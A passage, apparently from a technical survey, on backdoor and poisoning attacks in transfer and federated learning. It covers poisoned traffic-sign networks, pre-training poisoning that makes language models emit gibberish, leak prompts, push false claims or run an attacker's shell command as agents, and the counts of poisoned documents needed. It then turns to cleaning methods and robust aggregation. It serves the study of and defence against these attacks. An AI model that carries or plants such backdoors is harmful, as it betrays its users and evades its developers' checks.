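| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The attack damage was 8.6 points on signs with the square and −2.2 points on ordinary signs, where the backdoored network was more accurate. A user who compared the two networks on clean Swedish photos would therefore have picked the backdoored one. Its average accuracy would also have been higher unless more than about a fifth of the signs carried the square.

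The comparison with the honest source matters because the square itself lowers accuracy. On Swedish warning signs, it cut the honest network's accuracy from 68.1% to 50.8%. Without that baseline, one might attribute the whole 13.3-point difference between the backdoored network's two results to the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues didn't train a network on Swedish signs alone, so the negative transfer gap is unknown. If such a network had correctly classified less than 61.6% of the signs with the square, the poisoned source would still have been worth using.

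### Why the backdoor survives retraining

In the last of the early layers, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the square was present. Retraining didn't change that layer, and the same neurons responded to the square on Swedish signs.

The later layers were new, which probably explains why the backdoor became so much weaker. Training changes the weight on a neuron's output in proportion to how active the neuron is. Clean Swedish photos hardly activate the neurons that detect the square, so training would have left the weights on their outputs close to their random starting values. When the square appears, these neurons send a strong signal through these largely untrained weights, which disturbs the decision but doesn't reliably produce a wrong answer.

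A further test supports the idea that these neurons caused the harm. When Gu and colleagues amplified them twentyfold in the US network before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the square and to 68.3% on ordinary signs. The first figure is about 25 points lower than with an honest source network, the drop given in the paper's abstract. With a hundredfold amplification, accuracy fell to 30.8% and 59.4%, and a user with an honest network for comparison would probably have noticed the loss on ordinary signs.

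### Poison in the pre-training data of language models

The user in the traffic-sign experiment left most of the network unchanged, but developers of language models retrain theirs much more thoroughly. They first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant. Somebody who posts poisoned text on the web can influence pre-training but normally not post-training.

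In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning to imitate good answers, then with direct preference optimisation to prefer better answers to worse ones. The researchers tested four planted behaviours in separate models.

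| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false claim | No | Consistent bias towards the adversary's choice |

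The third behaviour may have faded because post-training directly countered it. The clean data included safe answers to harmful requests, but no examples of how to respond to the trigger for gibberish. The backdoor didn't disappear entirely, though. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the models often produced incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer. The models were pre-trained on only about 5% of the data that a full version would use. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, although they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model.

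The fourth behaviour affects anyone who asks about the topic, so it isn't a backdoor. An ordinary test could catch it only if the test happened to include the right product or fact.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is a million tokens out of 100 billion. They estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset they used by editing Wikipedia alone.

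### A fixed number of documents

Larger models usually train on more text, so poisoning them would be harder if an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

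The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, by more than 50. The successful attacks raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the proportion of poisoned text was about 20 times smaller.

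These measurements describe the models at the end of pre-training. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether such backdoors would persist through realistic post-training.

### Backdoors that survive three stages of clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an agent run the attacker's chosen command on a user's computer. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing command-line tasks correctly.

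They tested two triggers. One was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a string that never occurs in ordinary text. The table gives the share of prompts with the trigger for which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
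| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack looks stronger over 32 attempts than it is on any single attempt. The largest model's results imply a success rate of at least 8% per attempt with the file path and at least 0.35% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger needs only one success.

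The backdoor was barely visible right after pre-training because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught them the format and so made the backdoor usable. In the largest model, the attack's success rate with the file path reached 92.0%. Two more stages of clean training hardly changed the rate, which was 91.3% after the second stage and 92.7% after the third.

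Persistence also depended heavily on how the attackers wrote the poisoned documents. The figures above come from the more durable of two styles. With the other style, the largest model's results were 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare string.

The attack weakened sharply with less poison. In a single run with the rare string, the largest model's rate was 20.0% with the original amount of poison and 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which made up 0.0005% of the training text. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in several ways, but a number of documents large enough to produce gibberish before post-training may be far too small to produce a more complicated behaviour after it.

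The poison did not visibly reduce performance on ordinary tasks. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Few organisations could pre-train a comparable model alone, so on ordinary prompts the negative transfer gap is almost certainly well below zero even with a poisoned source. Organisations that can't pre-train their own would usually have to replace a poisoned model with somebody else's, so they can learn more from attack damage on inputs with the trigger than from the gap.

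### When all participants inherit the same model

Federated learning can also start from a pre-trained model. *Grounding Foundation Models through Federated Transfer Learning* (2023) describes how a malicious server could backdoor a foundation model (a large model that many applications build on) and distribute it to participants. Each participant would then adapt the model to its own data and inherit the backdoor.

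Robust aggregation offers little protection in this case, because the backdoor is already in the shared model and every update may come from an honest participant. If training on clean data barely changes the weights that the backdoor uses, the median of the participants' updates barely changes them either, and the backdoor remains.

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, tested a related attack. In their system, the server uses a foundation model to generate 10,000 synthetic examples, trains an initial model on them and sends it to the participants, who train it on their own clean data for 50 rounds. The adversary compromises the foundation model so that some of the synthetic examples carry a backdoor.

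The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos of ten kinds of object. Each figure is the share of trigger-bearing images that the final model assigned to the adversary's chosen class. In the runs with 100 participants, the server picked ten at random each round.

| Participants | Their data | No attack | Adversarial participants | Compromised foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
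| 100 | Similar | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
| 100 | Different | 7.6% | 8.1% | 93.5% |
| 10 | Similar | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| 10 | Different | 11.3% | 29.4% | 92.1% |

Adversarial participants had almost no effect in the larger federation, where others sent many honest updates and the adversaries took part in only some of the rounds. The compromised foundation model, by contrast, reached every participant at the start. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 2.4 points of its level without an attack.

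Li and colleagues report that existing robust aggregation rules and clean-up methods gave insufficient protection. This may be partly specific to their system, where the server reuses the same synthetic examples in every round to combine the participants' models. That keeps reinforcing the backdoor while the participants' clean data may be weakening it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the backdoor would last if the server used the poisoned examples only once.

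In federated transfer learning, a server trains the early layers of a network on public data and freezes them, and the participants jointly train only the layers on top. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement with an honest server and one adversarial participant. Because the early layers are frozen, the adversary can't train the network to detect new features and has to exploit those it already detects.

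The attack still worked about 80% of the time on average across nine datasets, three of them medical, and 96.7% of the time in the best case. Arazzi and colleagues tested six defences. Some helped on particular datasets, but none worked in every setting.

An adversary who controlled the frozen layers would have an easier task, since it could plant a feature that detects the trigger before anyone else joined. Neither experiment measures this: Li and colleagues let participants retrain the whole network, and Arazzi and colleagues use frozen layers that aren't poisoned. The closest evidence is the traffic-sign experiment, in which a single user trained new layers on top of poisoned ones. Adding more participants wouldn't obviously weaken the attack, because their clean data wouldn't contain the trigger either.

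### Cleaning by further training

The simplest way to clean an inherited model is to keep training it on clean data. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or even whether the model has a backdoor, but must have enough clean data and be able to change the layers that contain the backdoor. The Swedish network kept its backdoor partly because the user retrained only the last three layers.

In most of Souly and colleagues' tests of this method, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the test with Llama, it made the model comply with harmful requests.

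| Model | When the poison entered | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Pre-training | At least 1,700 more steps of pre-training | Declined slowly |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Pre-training | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Near 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
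| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | Near 0% |

In the first test, how quickly the attack weakened depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the training data, even though the attack had worked almost perfectly in every version before retraining. A learner who inherits a model cannot know how long a backdoor in it would last.

The second and third tests overstate how well retraining removes planted behaviour. Teaching a model to answer German questions in English directly opposes the planted behaviour, and a real defender wouldn't know which behaviour to oppose. The Llama test avoids this problem because its clean examples were unrelated to harmful requests. But its poison entered during fine-tuning rather than pre-training, and removing it took a large amount of clean data. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained kept their backdoor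 through three clean stages.

Further training can also damage the model. As a control, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples with no poison, and its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop occurred because the questions were multiple-choice and the fine-tuning examples weren't. Still, further training on a small or narrow clean dataset could harm performance on ordinary inputs more than it helps by weakening a backdoor that might not exist.

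### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes the neurons that a backdoor uses. The learner runs clean inputs through the model, records how active each neuron is and deletes the least active ones. The learner usually then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. Only the fine-tuning requires the clean inputs to be labeled.

Pruning might work on the traffic-sign network because its backdoor relied on neurons that barely responded to ordinary signs. They must have responded a little, since amplifying them twentyfold lowered the Swedish network's accuracy on ordinary signs by 6.6 points. An adversary who knew the learner would prune could also try to make the backdoor depend on neurons that ordinary inputs need, so that deleting them would damage the model. Pruning is riskier still for a language model, because any clean sample covers only a small part of what the model can do. A neuron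 that is inactive on the sample might be essential for a rare language or an unusual programming task.

The learner can also use distillation to clean the inherited model. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses that copy as a teacher. It then trains the original to match the teacher on clean inputs, often in its internal activations as well as its final outputs. Since a teacher's outputs contain more information than labels do, this could help when clean data is scarce. But if the teacher still has the backdoor, matching it on clean inputs doesn't train the original to remove the backdoor.

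Souly and colleagues list pruning and distillation among the known defences, but they tested only further training. They also warn that fine-tuning on harmless examples can be ineffective for large models. This is also a problem for pruning and distillation, which usually include a fine-tuning step.

### Checking whether the cleaning worked

A learner who doesn't know the trigger can't directly measure whether a backdoor is gone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors during pre-training, with triggers they know, and check which ones survive to the end. This gives a rough idea of how well a training process removes poison, but it can't prove that a model is clean. In the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained, one trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts and another on 10.5%, so a developer who had planted only the second would have badly underestimated how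 well the first survived.

For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run. A developer can restrict what the agent may do, ask a person to confirm risky commands or use another model to screen them. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command. These checks wouldn't help against a model that recommends the wrong product or states a false fact, because the harm is in the text itself.

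## Deciding how much to learn from participants when some are adversarial

A federated learning server usually sends every participant the same model, but a participant can decide how much of it to use. Allouah and colleagues ask how much an honest participant should take from the others when some of them are adversarial, and whether it should collaborate at all. In their setup, participant i trains its own model to minimise

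(1 − λ)Lᵢ + λL_C,

where Lᵢ is the model's loss on the participant's own data, L_C is its average loss over all honest participants' data, and λ is the collaboration level. At λ = 0 the participant learns alone. At λ = 1 it aims for the same model as everyone else, as in ordinary federated learning. No participant can calculate L_C exactly, because nobody knows who is honest, so each one approximates it with a robust aggregation rule. The best collaboration level therefore depends partly on how good that rule is.

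### Measuring a robust aggregation rule

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure of this called (f, κ)-robustness. Suppose n participants send the vectors v₁, …, vₙ, and at most f of them are adversarial, with f below n/2. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set U of n − f participants,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖vᵢ − v̄‖² over the participants in U),

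where v̄ is the average of the vectors in U. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors. The condition must hold for every possible U because the rule doesn't know which participants are honest. A smaller κ means a better rule. If all the honest vectors are identical, their variance is zero and the rule has to return exactly that vector, whatever the adversaries send.

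No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), as a small example illustrates. Suppose one of five participants may be adversarial, four send 0 and one sends 1. If the four are honest, they agree exactly, so the rule must return 0. But if the participant that sent 1 is honest and one of the others is adversarial, the honest average is 1/4, the honest variance is 3/16, and the squared error of returning 0 is 1/16. The error is a third of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

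Common rules do worse than this limit, which is 0.25 with 100 adversaries among 600 participants. Leaving out constant factors, the guarantees in *Fixing by Mixing* give a κ of about 0.31 for the trimmed mean and 1.56 for the median. The median's κ stays at about 1 even without adversaries, because the median of lopsided honest values can be some distance from their average.

The same paper proposes nearest neighbour mixing to improve such rules. Before aggregating, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself. In the earlier example, four honest participants sent 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 and an adversary sent 50. Mixing changes each honest value to 1.05 and the adversary's value to 13.3. The median is then 1.05, the honest average, instead of 1.1. In general, mixing reduces the κ of rules like the median to the order of f/n, which is the best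 any rule can achieve, up to a constant factor.

### The best level for estimating a mean

Allouah and colleagues first consider participants that each want to estimate the mean of their own data distribution. Participant i has m samples with variance σ², so its sample average has an error variance of v = σ²/m. The participant weights this average by 1 − λ and the robust aggregate of everyone's averages by λ.

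The resulting estimate has three sources of error. One is the sampling noise in the participant's own average. Another is the difference between its true average and that of the honest participants as a group, whose square we can call D². The third is the error of the aggregation rule, which is at most κ times the variance of the honest participants' averages. That variance is about v + Δ², where Δ² is the variance of their true averages. When there are many honest participants, Allouah and colleagues' bound on the expected squared error is approximately

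3[(1 − λ)²v + λ²(D² + κ(v + Δ²))].

The factor of 3 allows for the errors reinforcing one another, and it doesn't affect which λ is best. The rest has the same form as the two-estimate formula in the first section, with b = D² + κ(v + Δ²) as the error of the import. The best level is therefore

λ* = v/(v + b).

For a typical participant, D² is about equal to Δ², and the formula simplifies to

λ* = 1/(1 + κ) × v/(v + Δ²).

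The second factor is the best level without adversaries. The first is the reduction that their presence requires.

The simulations are the ones from the first section, with 600 participants, up to 150 of them adversarial. The researchers calculated the best level using κ = f/(n − 2f), the lowest possible value. The table gives the results for different numbers of adversaries, and for one case with far more data.

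| Adversarial participants | Samples each | κ | Own error, v | Import's error, b | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 11.25 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.10 | 11.25 | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.25 | 11.25 | 7.8 | 0.59 |
| 150 | 20 | 0.50 | 11.25 | 11.6 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

The best level falls gradually as the number of adversaries grows. With 150 adversaries, a quarter of all participants, b slightly exceeds v, which suggests that relying entirely on the aggregate would be a little worse than learning alone. The best level is still about a half, because mixing two equally poor estimates gives a better one if their errors are unrelated.

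Sample size matters much more. With 2,000 samples, the participant's own average is so precise that other people's data can barely improve it. The best level of collaboration would be only 0.03 even if everyone were honest. Full collaboration would be a serious mistake, because b is about 45 times v, and most of b comes from honest differences between participants.

The best level also varies between participants. With 100 adversaries and 20 samples each, a participant whose true average matches the group's should use a level of 0.75, while one whose true average is two standard deviations away should use 0.36. But a participant with only 20 noisy samples can't easily tell which of these it is.

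The best level of collaboration also depends on the aggregation rule. If the server used the plain median, whose κ is about 1.56, the best level for a typical participant would fall from 0.59 to 0.29. Adversaries limit how much a participant should collaborate even when its own data are almost worthless. As v grows, λ* approaches 1/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 with 100 adversaries. In the simulations, the best level also never reached 1, even when the samples were very noisy.

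Allouah and colleagues compared the level given by the formula with the level that gave the lowest error in simulation, and the two followed similar trends. With 150 adversaries, the best level gave half the error of learning alone, close to the 49% reduction the formula implies. The simulated adversaries flipped the sign of what they sent, and the researchers centred the true averages on 10 so that flipping would do some harm. A value near −10 is quite easy to spot among values near 10, so a more careful adversary might have done more damage.

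### When a classifier should learn alone

For classification, Allouah and colleagues derive a similar result from a bound on how much worse the participant's model is than the best model for its own task. With many participants and enough training, the bound has roughly this form:

aλ² + 2λΦ + 4β(1 − λ)/√m.

The first term is the error that adversaries can introduce during training. Its coefficient a is proportional to κG², where G² is an upper bound on how much the honest participants' gradients differ. A gradient is the direction and size of the model change computed from a participant's data. The second term is the error from training partly on other participants' tasks, where Φ measures how much the participant's data distribution differs from the honest average. The third term is the error from having only m examples, and β grows with the complexity of the model. Collaboration reduces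 the third term and increases the other two.

Minimising this expression and dropping constants and logarithms gives

λ* ≈ (√(C/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)G²),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here C is the model's pseudo-dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern it can fit. If Φ exceeds √(C/m), the participant should learn alone. Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives the same threshold for deciding when to ignore an imported dataset.

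Suppose Φ is 0.2 and C is 25. With 100 local examples, √(C/m) is 0.5, which is above Φ, so collaboration can help. If G² is also 5, the best level is 0.6 when a tenth of the participants are adversarial and 0.3 when a fifth are. With 2,500 local examples, √(C/m) is only 0.1, so the participant should learn alone even if nobody is adversarial. These numbers only illustrate how the formula behaves, since the dropped constants could move the threshold considerably.

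Heterogeneity enters the formula twice, as Φ and as G². Φ helps determine whether to collaborate at all, and G² multiplies the fraction of adversaries, so the same number of adversaries does more harm when honest participants disagree more.

The proof requires each participant's loss to be strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty satisfies this condition, but neural networks generally don't. The proof also takes the limit G² as given. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues argue that assuming such a limit in advance can make guarantees too pessimistic even for simple regression. They instead derive the differences between gradients from the differences between participants' true models, the noise in their labels and the model's starting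 point.

### Phishing sites and handwritten digits

Allouah and colleagues tested these ideas by detecting phishing with logistic regression and recognising the handwritten digits in MNIST with a small neural network. Each experiment had 20 participants. The researchers gave them different mixtures of classes and tested each participant's model on data with the same mixture as that participant's training data. In the main experiments, the adversaries flipped the signs of their gradients, and the honest participants defended themselves with nearest neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean.

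With nine adversaries, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy on the participants' own test data, even though the honest participants were still in the majority and used a leading defence. Participants that trained alone did better, so the negative transfer gap was positive. The lower limit on κ helps explain this result. With 20 participants, the limit is 0.21 for three adversaries, 0.75 for six and 4.5 for nine. With nine, even the best possible rule can have a squared error several times the variance of the honest gradients.

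When data were scarce, an intermediate level gave the best accuracy on MNIST with three or six adversaries and on the phishing task with three. With nine adversaries, participants still gained a lot by reducing the level from 1. In the phishing experiments, the more examples participants had, the fewer adversaries it took to make learning alone the better choice. This agrees with the mean-estimation formula, in which more local data make b larger relative to v.

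The MNIST results suggest that the main conclusions hold beyond convex losses. However, the researchers tested only two attacks, sign flipping and Auto-FOE, and they tested Auto-FOE only on the phishing task. An attack designed to exploit a particular participant's collaboration level might change which level is best.

The training method also requires a lot of computation and communication. For each step of one participant's model, every other participant must calculate a gradient for that model. At every step, 20 participants would send each other 380 gradients, and 600 participants would send about 360,000. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge the inefficiency and present the method mainly as a way to study the problem.

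### Why malice and difference compound

A server that receives an unusual update can't tell whether it is an attack to ignore or useful information from an honest participant with unusual data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that this ambiguity limits how well any algorithm can perform.

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose 100 participants want to estimate their average, and 90 report 0 while ten report 10. The right answer is 1 if everyone is honest, but 0 if the ten are adversaries pretending to have unusual data. The server receives the same messages in both situations, so it gives the same answer, which must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. More computation or rounds of training wouldn't help, because the adversaries can keep pretending indefinitely.

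Suppose a fraction δ of participants are adversarial and the variance of the honest gradients is at most ζ². For any algorithm, there is a case in which the squared gradient of the honest participants' average loss, which would be zero at the best shared model, is at least on the order of δζ². If the loss is strongly convex, it also stays above its minimum by at least the order of δζ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. In the example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 10, and the proof gives a floor of δζ²/4 = 0.25, the square of 0.5.

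Because the floor is a product, it disappears if there are no adversaries or if all the honest participants have the same data. Otherwise, doubling either δ or ζ² doubles it. Better aggregation rules can bring the error down towards the floor but not below it.

The floor applies to a single model that serves all the honest participants. An individual honest participant can still do well, because it knows that it is honest itself. If the ten unusual participants in the example are honest and have plenty of data, they can keep their own estimate of 10. The floor also doesn't determine whether joining causes negative transfer, since a participant with very little data may still be better off with a slightly corrupted shared model than with anything it could train alone.

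Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack based on this ambiguity, in which all the adversaries copy one honest participant. A filter can't separate their updates from genuine ones because they are exact copies of one. The copies give that participant's data more weight and everyone else's less. The researchers tested the attack on MNIST with 25 participants, five of them adversarial. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model.

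| Aggregation rule | Participants have similar data | Participants have different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Krum picks the single update that is closest to its neighbours, so five copies of one update have an advantage. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits how far any update can pull the result from a starting guess. Bucketing averages the updates in small random groups, here pairs, before applying the aggregation rule. This makes the inputs more alike, but one adversary can contaminate a whole group.

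Plain averaging did best against this attack, but it does not protect against an adversary that sends an enormous update. Adversaries who know the server's rule can choose their attack to suit it. Five years later, *ProDiGy* (2025) still states that heterogeneity makes it increasingly hard to distinguish adversarial updates from honest ones.

The lower bound depends on honest participants still disagreeing at the best shared model. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach the optimum despite adversaries if the adversaries are few enough and one model can fit every honest participant's data. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero during training, so anyone who still sends a large one stands out. The researchers expect most large neural networks to be able to fit all the data in this way. However, one model can't do so when participants need different answers to the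 same input, as when two people type the same words but mean to finish the sentence differently.

Another approach is to share only the part of the model on which participants agree. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues have participants jointly learn a representation of the inputs, while each keeps its own final layer. Their error bound contains no permanent penalty for differences between participants' tasks, and the remaining terms shrink with more data or training. This approach relies on participants having a useful representation in common, so an honest participant whose task needs different features might still do poorly.

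Trusted data can also help. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) assumes an honest server with its own trustworthy dataset. The method needs only one honest participant besides the server and doesn't need to know how many adversaries there are. But trusted data mainly show which updates are useful for the task the data represent, so an honest participant with a very different task could look as unhelpful as an attacker.

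### Estimating the level during training

Allouah and colleagues found the best levels in their experiments by training at many levels and comparing the results. A real participant would have to choose a level beforehand or adjust it during training. The formulas are of limited use because they require the participant to know how many adversaries there are and how far its own data differ from everyone else's.

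One solution is to keep checking the shared model's accuracy. *pMixFed* (2025) describes a method that updates each participant's mixing weight every round according to the accuracy of the shared model and the participant's own model. This is close to measuring the negative transfer gap during training. It would respond to an attack that made the shared model less accurate, but not to a backdoor. The measurement is also noisy for participants with little data, which most need help. If a participant can set aside 100 examples for testing and its model is 90% accurate, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which may be larger than the difference in accuracy between a good mixing weight and a bad one.

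*Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) describes a way to set the weight without testing every option. Participants fine-tune a Llama language model both together and alone, then merge the two versions. The weight depends on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine a model's parameters. On commonsense reasoning tasks, nearly every participant did best at an intermediate weight, and the estimated weight on the shared version rose as its training progressed. Because the method gives more weight to a more precisely determined model, it might also give a high weight to a shared model that adversaries had trained thoroughly towards the wrong answers.

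Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, let each participant choose its collaborators again at every step. Let gᵢ be participant i's gradient and gₖ participant k's gradient for the same model. The weight on k increases with

r = 1 − ‖gₖ − gᵢ‖²/‖gᵢ‖²,

and is zero if r is negative. Early in training, gᵢ might have a length of 10 and differ from gₖ by 3, which gives r = 0.91. Later, gᵢ might have shrunk to a length of 2 while the difference stayed at 3. Then r is negative, and i stops learning from k. A participant therefore collaborates widely at first, then only with similar participants, and may finish training alone.

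This rule was designed for honest participants, but it should also limit adversaries. If r is positive, gₖ points at least partly in the same direction as gᵢ, so a small enough step along it still reduces participant i's loss. An adversary that sent anything clearly harmful would get no weight. However, this protection requires participant i to know its true gradient. It has only a noisy estimate from its own data, and an adversary could hide a consistent bias within the noise.

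Other recent methods also adapt to differences between participants. Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet (2026), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, learn from the data how much weight each participant should give each of the others. Their method can move between full collaboration and learning alone without knowing in advance how much participants differ. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that, even without attackers, most personalised methods in its comparison failed to beat local training. It proposes one that did, by adjusting the balance between shared and local knowledge in each round.

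Work on adversaries more often trains a single shared model and adjusts how much weight each participant gets. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes a server that learns these weights together with the model's parameters, and tests the method against five attacks. This may reduce adversaries' influence, but an honest participant still has to decide how much to trust the resulting model for its own task.

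Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi (2025), in *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, estimate a personal level in the presence of adversaries, though for a very simple task. The honest participants belong to several equally common groups, each with its own average. Every participant has one observation with a variance of 1 and wants to know its group's average. The server discards observations that have few others nearby and sorts the rest into clusters. It then sends out an estimated average for each cluster and an estimate of that average's quality. To estimate the quality, it compares the number of observations in the cluster with the number expected from honest participants, since an excess suggests that adversaries have added their own.

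Each participant finds the cluster closest to its own observation and mixes the two, giving higher-quality clusters more weight. If no cluster is close enough, the participant uses only its own observation. A participant that learns alone has an expected squared error of 1. With very many participants, the average error under this method is at most about the ratio of adversaries to honest participants. With one adversary for every five honest participants, this bound is about 0.2, and no method can guarantee an error below about 0.04.

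These guarantees require groups that are at least 13.5 standard deviations apart, which makes honest differences much easier to recognise than they would be in most real data. Even with this separation, results vary between groups in a way that the average does not show. Adversaries who make up a small fraction of participants can still outnumber an entire group, so they can target a few groups and ruin the server's estimates for them. Managoli and colleagues designed the quality estimates for this situation. Participants in the targeted groups fall back on their own observations and have an error close to 1, so they gain almost nothing from the federation but lose little by joining it.

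## Word prediction on Reddit and the cost of robust aggregation

A server's operator has to choose an aggregation rule before knowing whether anyone will attack, so participants lose accuracy under a robust rule even when all of them are honest. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) measured this loss for each participant by comparing the shared model's accuracy on the participant's own data with the accuracy of a model the participant had trained alone.

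Yu and colleagues' main experiment used posts by 80,000 Reddit users, each of whom had written between 150 and 500. The model was trained to predict the next word for 5,000 rounds, with 100 users in each round. They used the first 90% of each user's posts for training and the rest for testing. They also divided the CIFAR-10 photos among 100 simulated participants, giving each a different mixture of classes.

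They trained shared models with plain averaging, with the median, and with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the size of each update and adds random noise so that the model reveals less about any one participant. The table gives the share of participants for whom the shared model was less accurate than their own model.

| Aggregation rule | Reddit users worse off | CIFAR-10 participants worse off |
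|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.22% | 1% |
| Differential privacy | 21.16% | 11% |
| Median | 52.15% | 34% |

None of these experiments included an attack, so the figures measure how much robust aggregation hurts performance but don't measure how well it protects against attacks. With median aggregation, slightly more than half of the Reddit users had a negative transfer gap above zero, so the typical user gained nothing by joining.

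Switching from averaging to the median lowered the Reddit users' accuracy by 2.81 points on average, from about 20%. The CIFAR-10 participants lost 11.89 points, yet fewer of them ended up with a shared model worse than their own. This suggests that many Reddit users had been gaining so little from the shared model that a small loss erased the gain. Each user had only 15 to 50 test posts, so some must have been counted as better or worse off by chance. But chance can't easily explain why the share of users who were worse off rose from 9% to 52%, because the users' own models and test posts were the same in both comparisons.

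### Why the median hurts honest participants

Suppose five honest participants send updates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 for one parameter. The mean is 1.8, so the fifth participant pulls the result towards its own data. The median is 1, the same as it would be without the fifth participant.

This explains how the median can hurt one unusual participant, but on Reddit it hurt most of them. A likely reason is that the median treats each parameter separately, and almost everyone is unusual in some respect. Suppose the model has five parameters, and each participant sends 5 for a different one and 1 for the other four. The median is then 1 for every parameter, and the shared model loses what was distinctive about all five participants. The median is also further than the mean from what each participant sent, with a total squared distance of 16 compared with 12.8.

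Rare words could cause this problem in a language model. If ten of the 100 users in a round type a particular word, the other 90 updates won't help the model predict it, and the median will be close to those 90.

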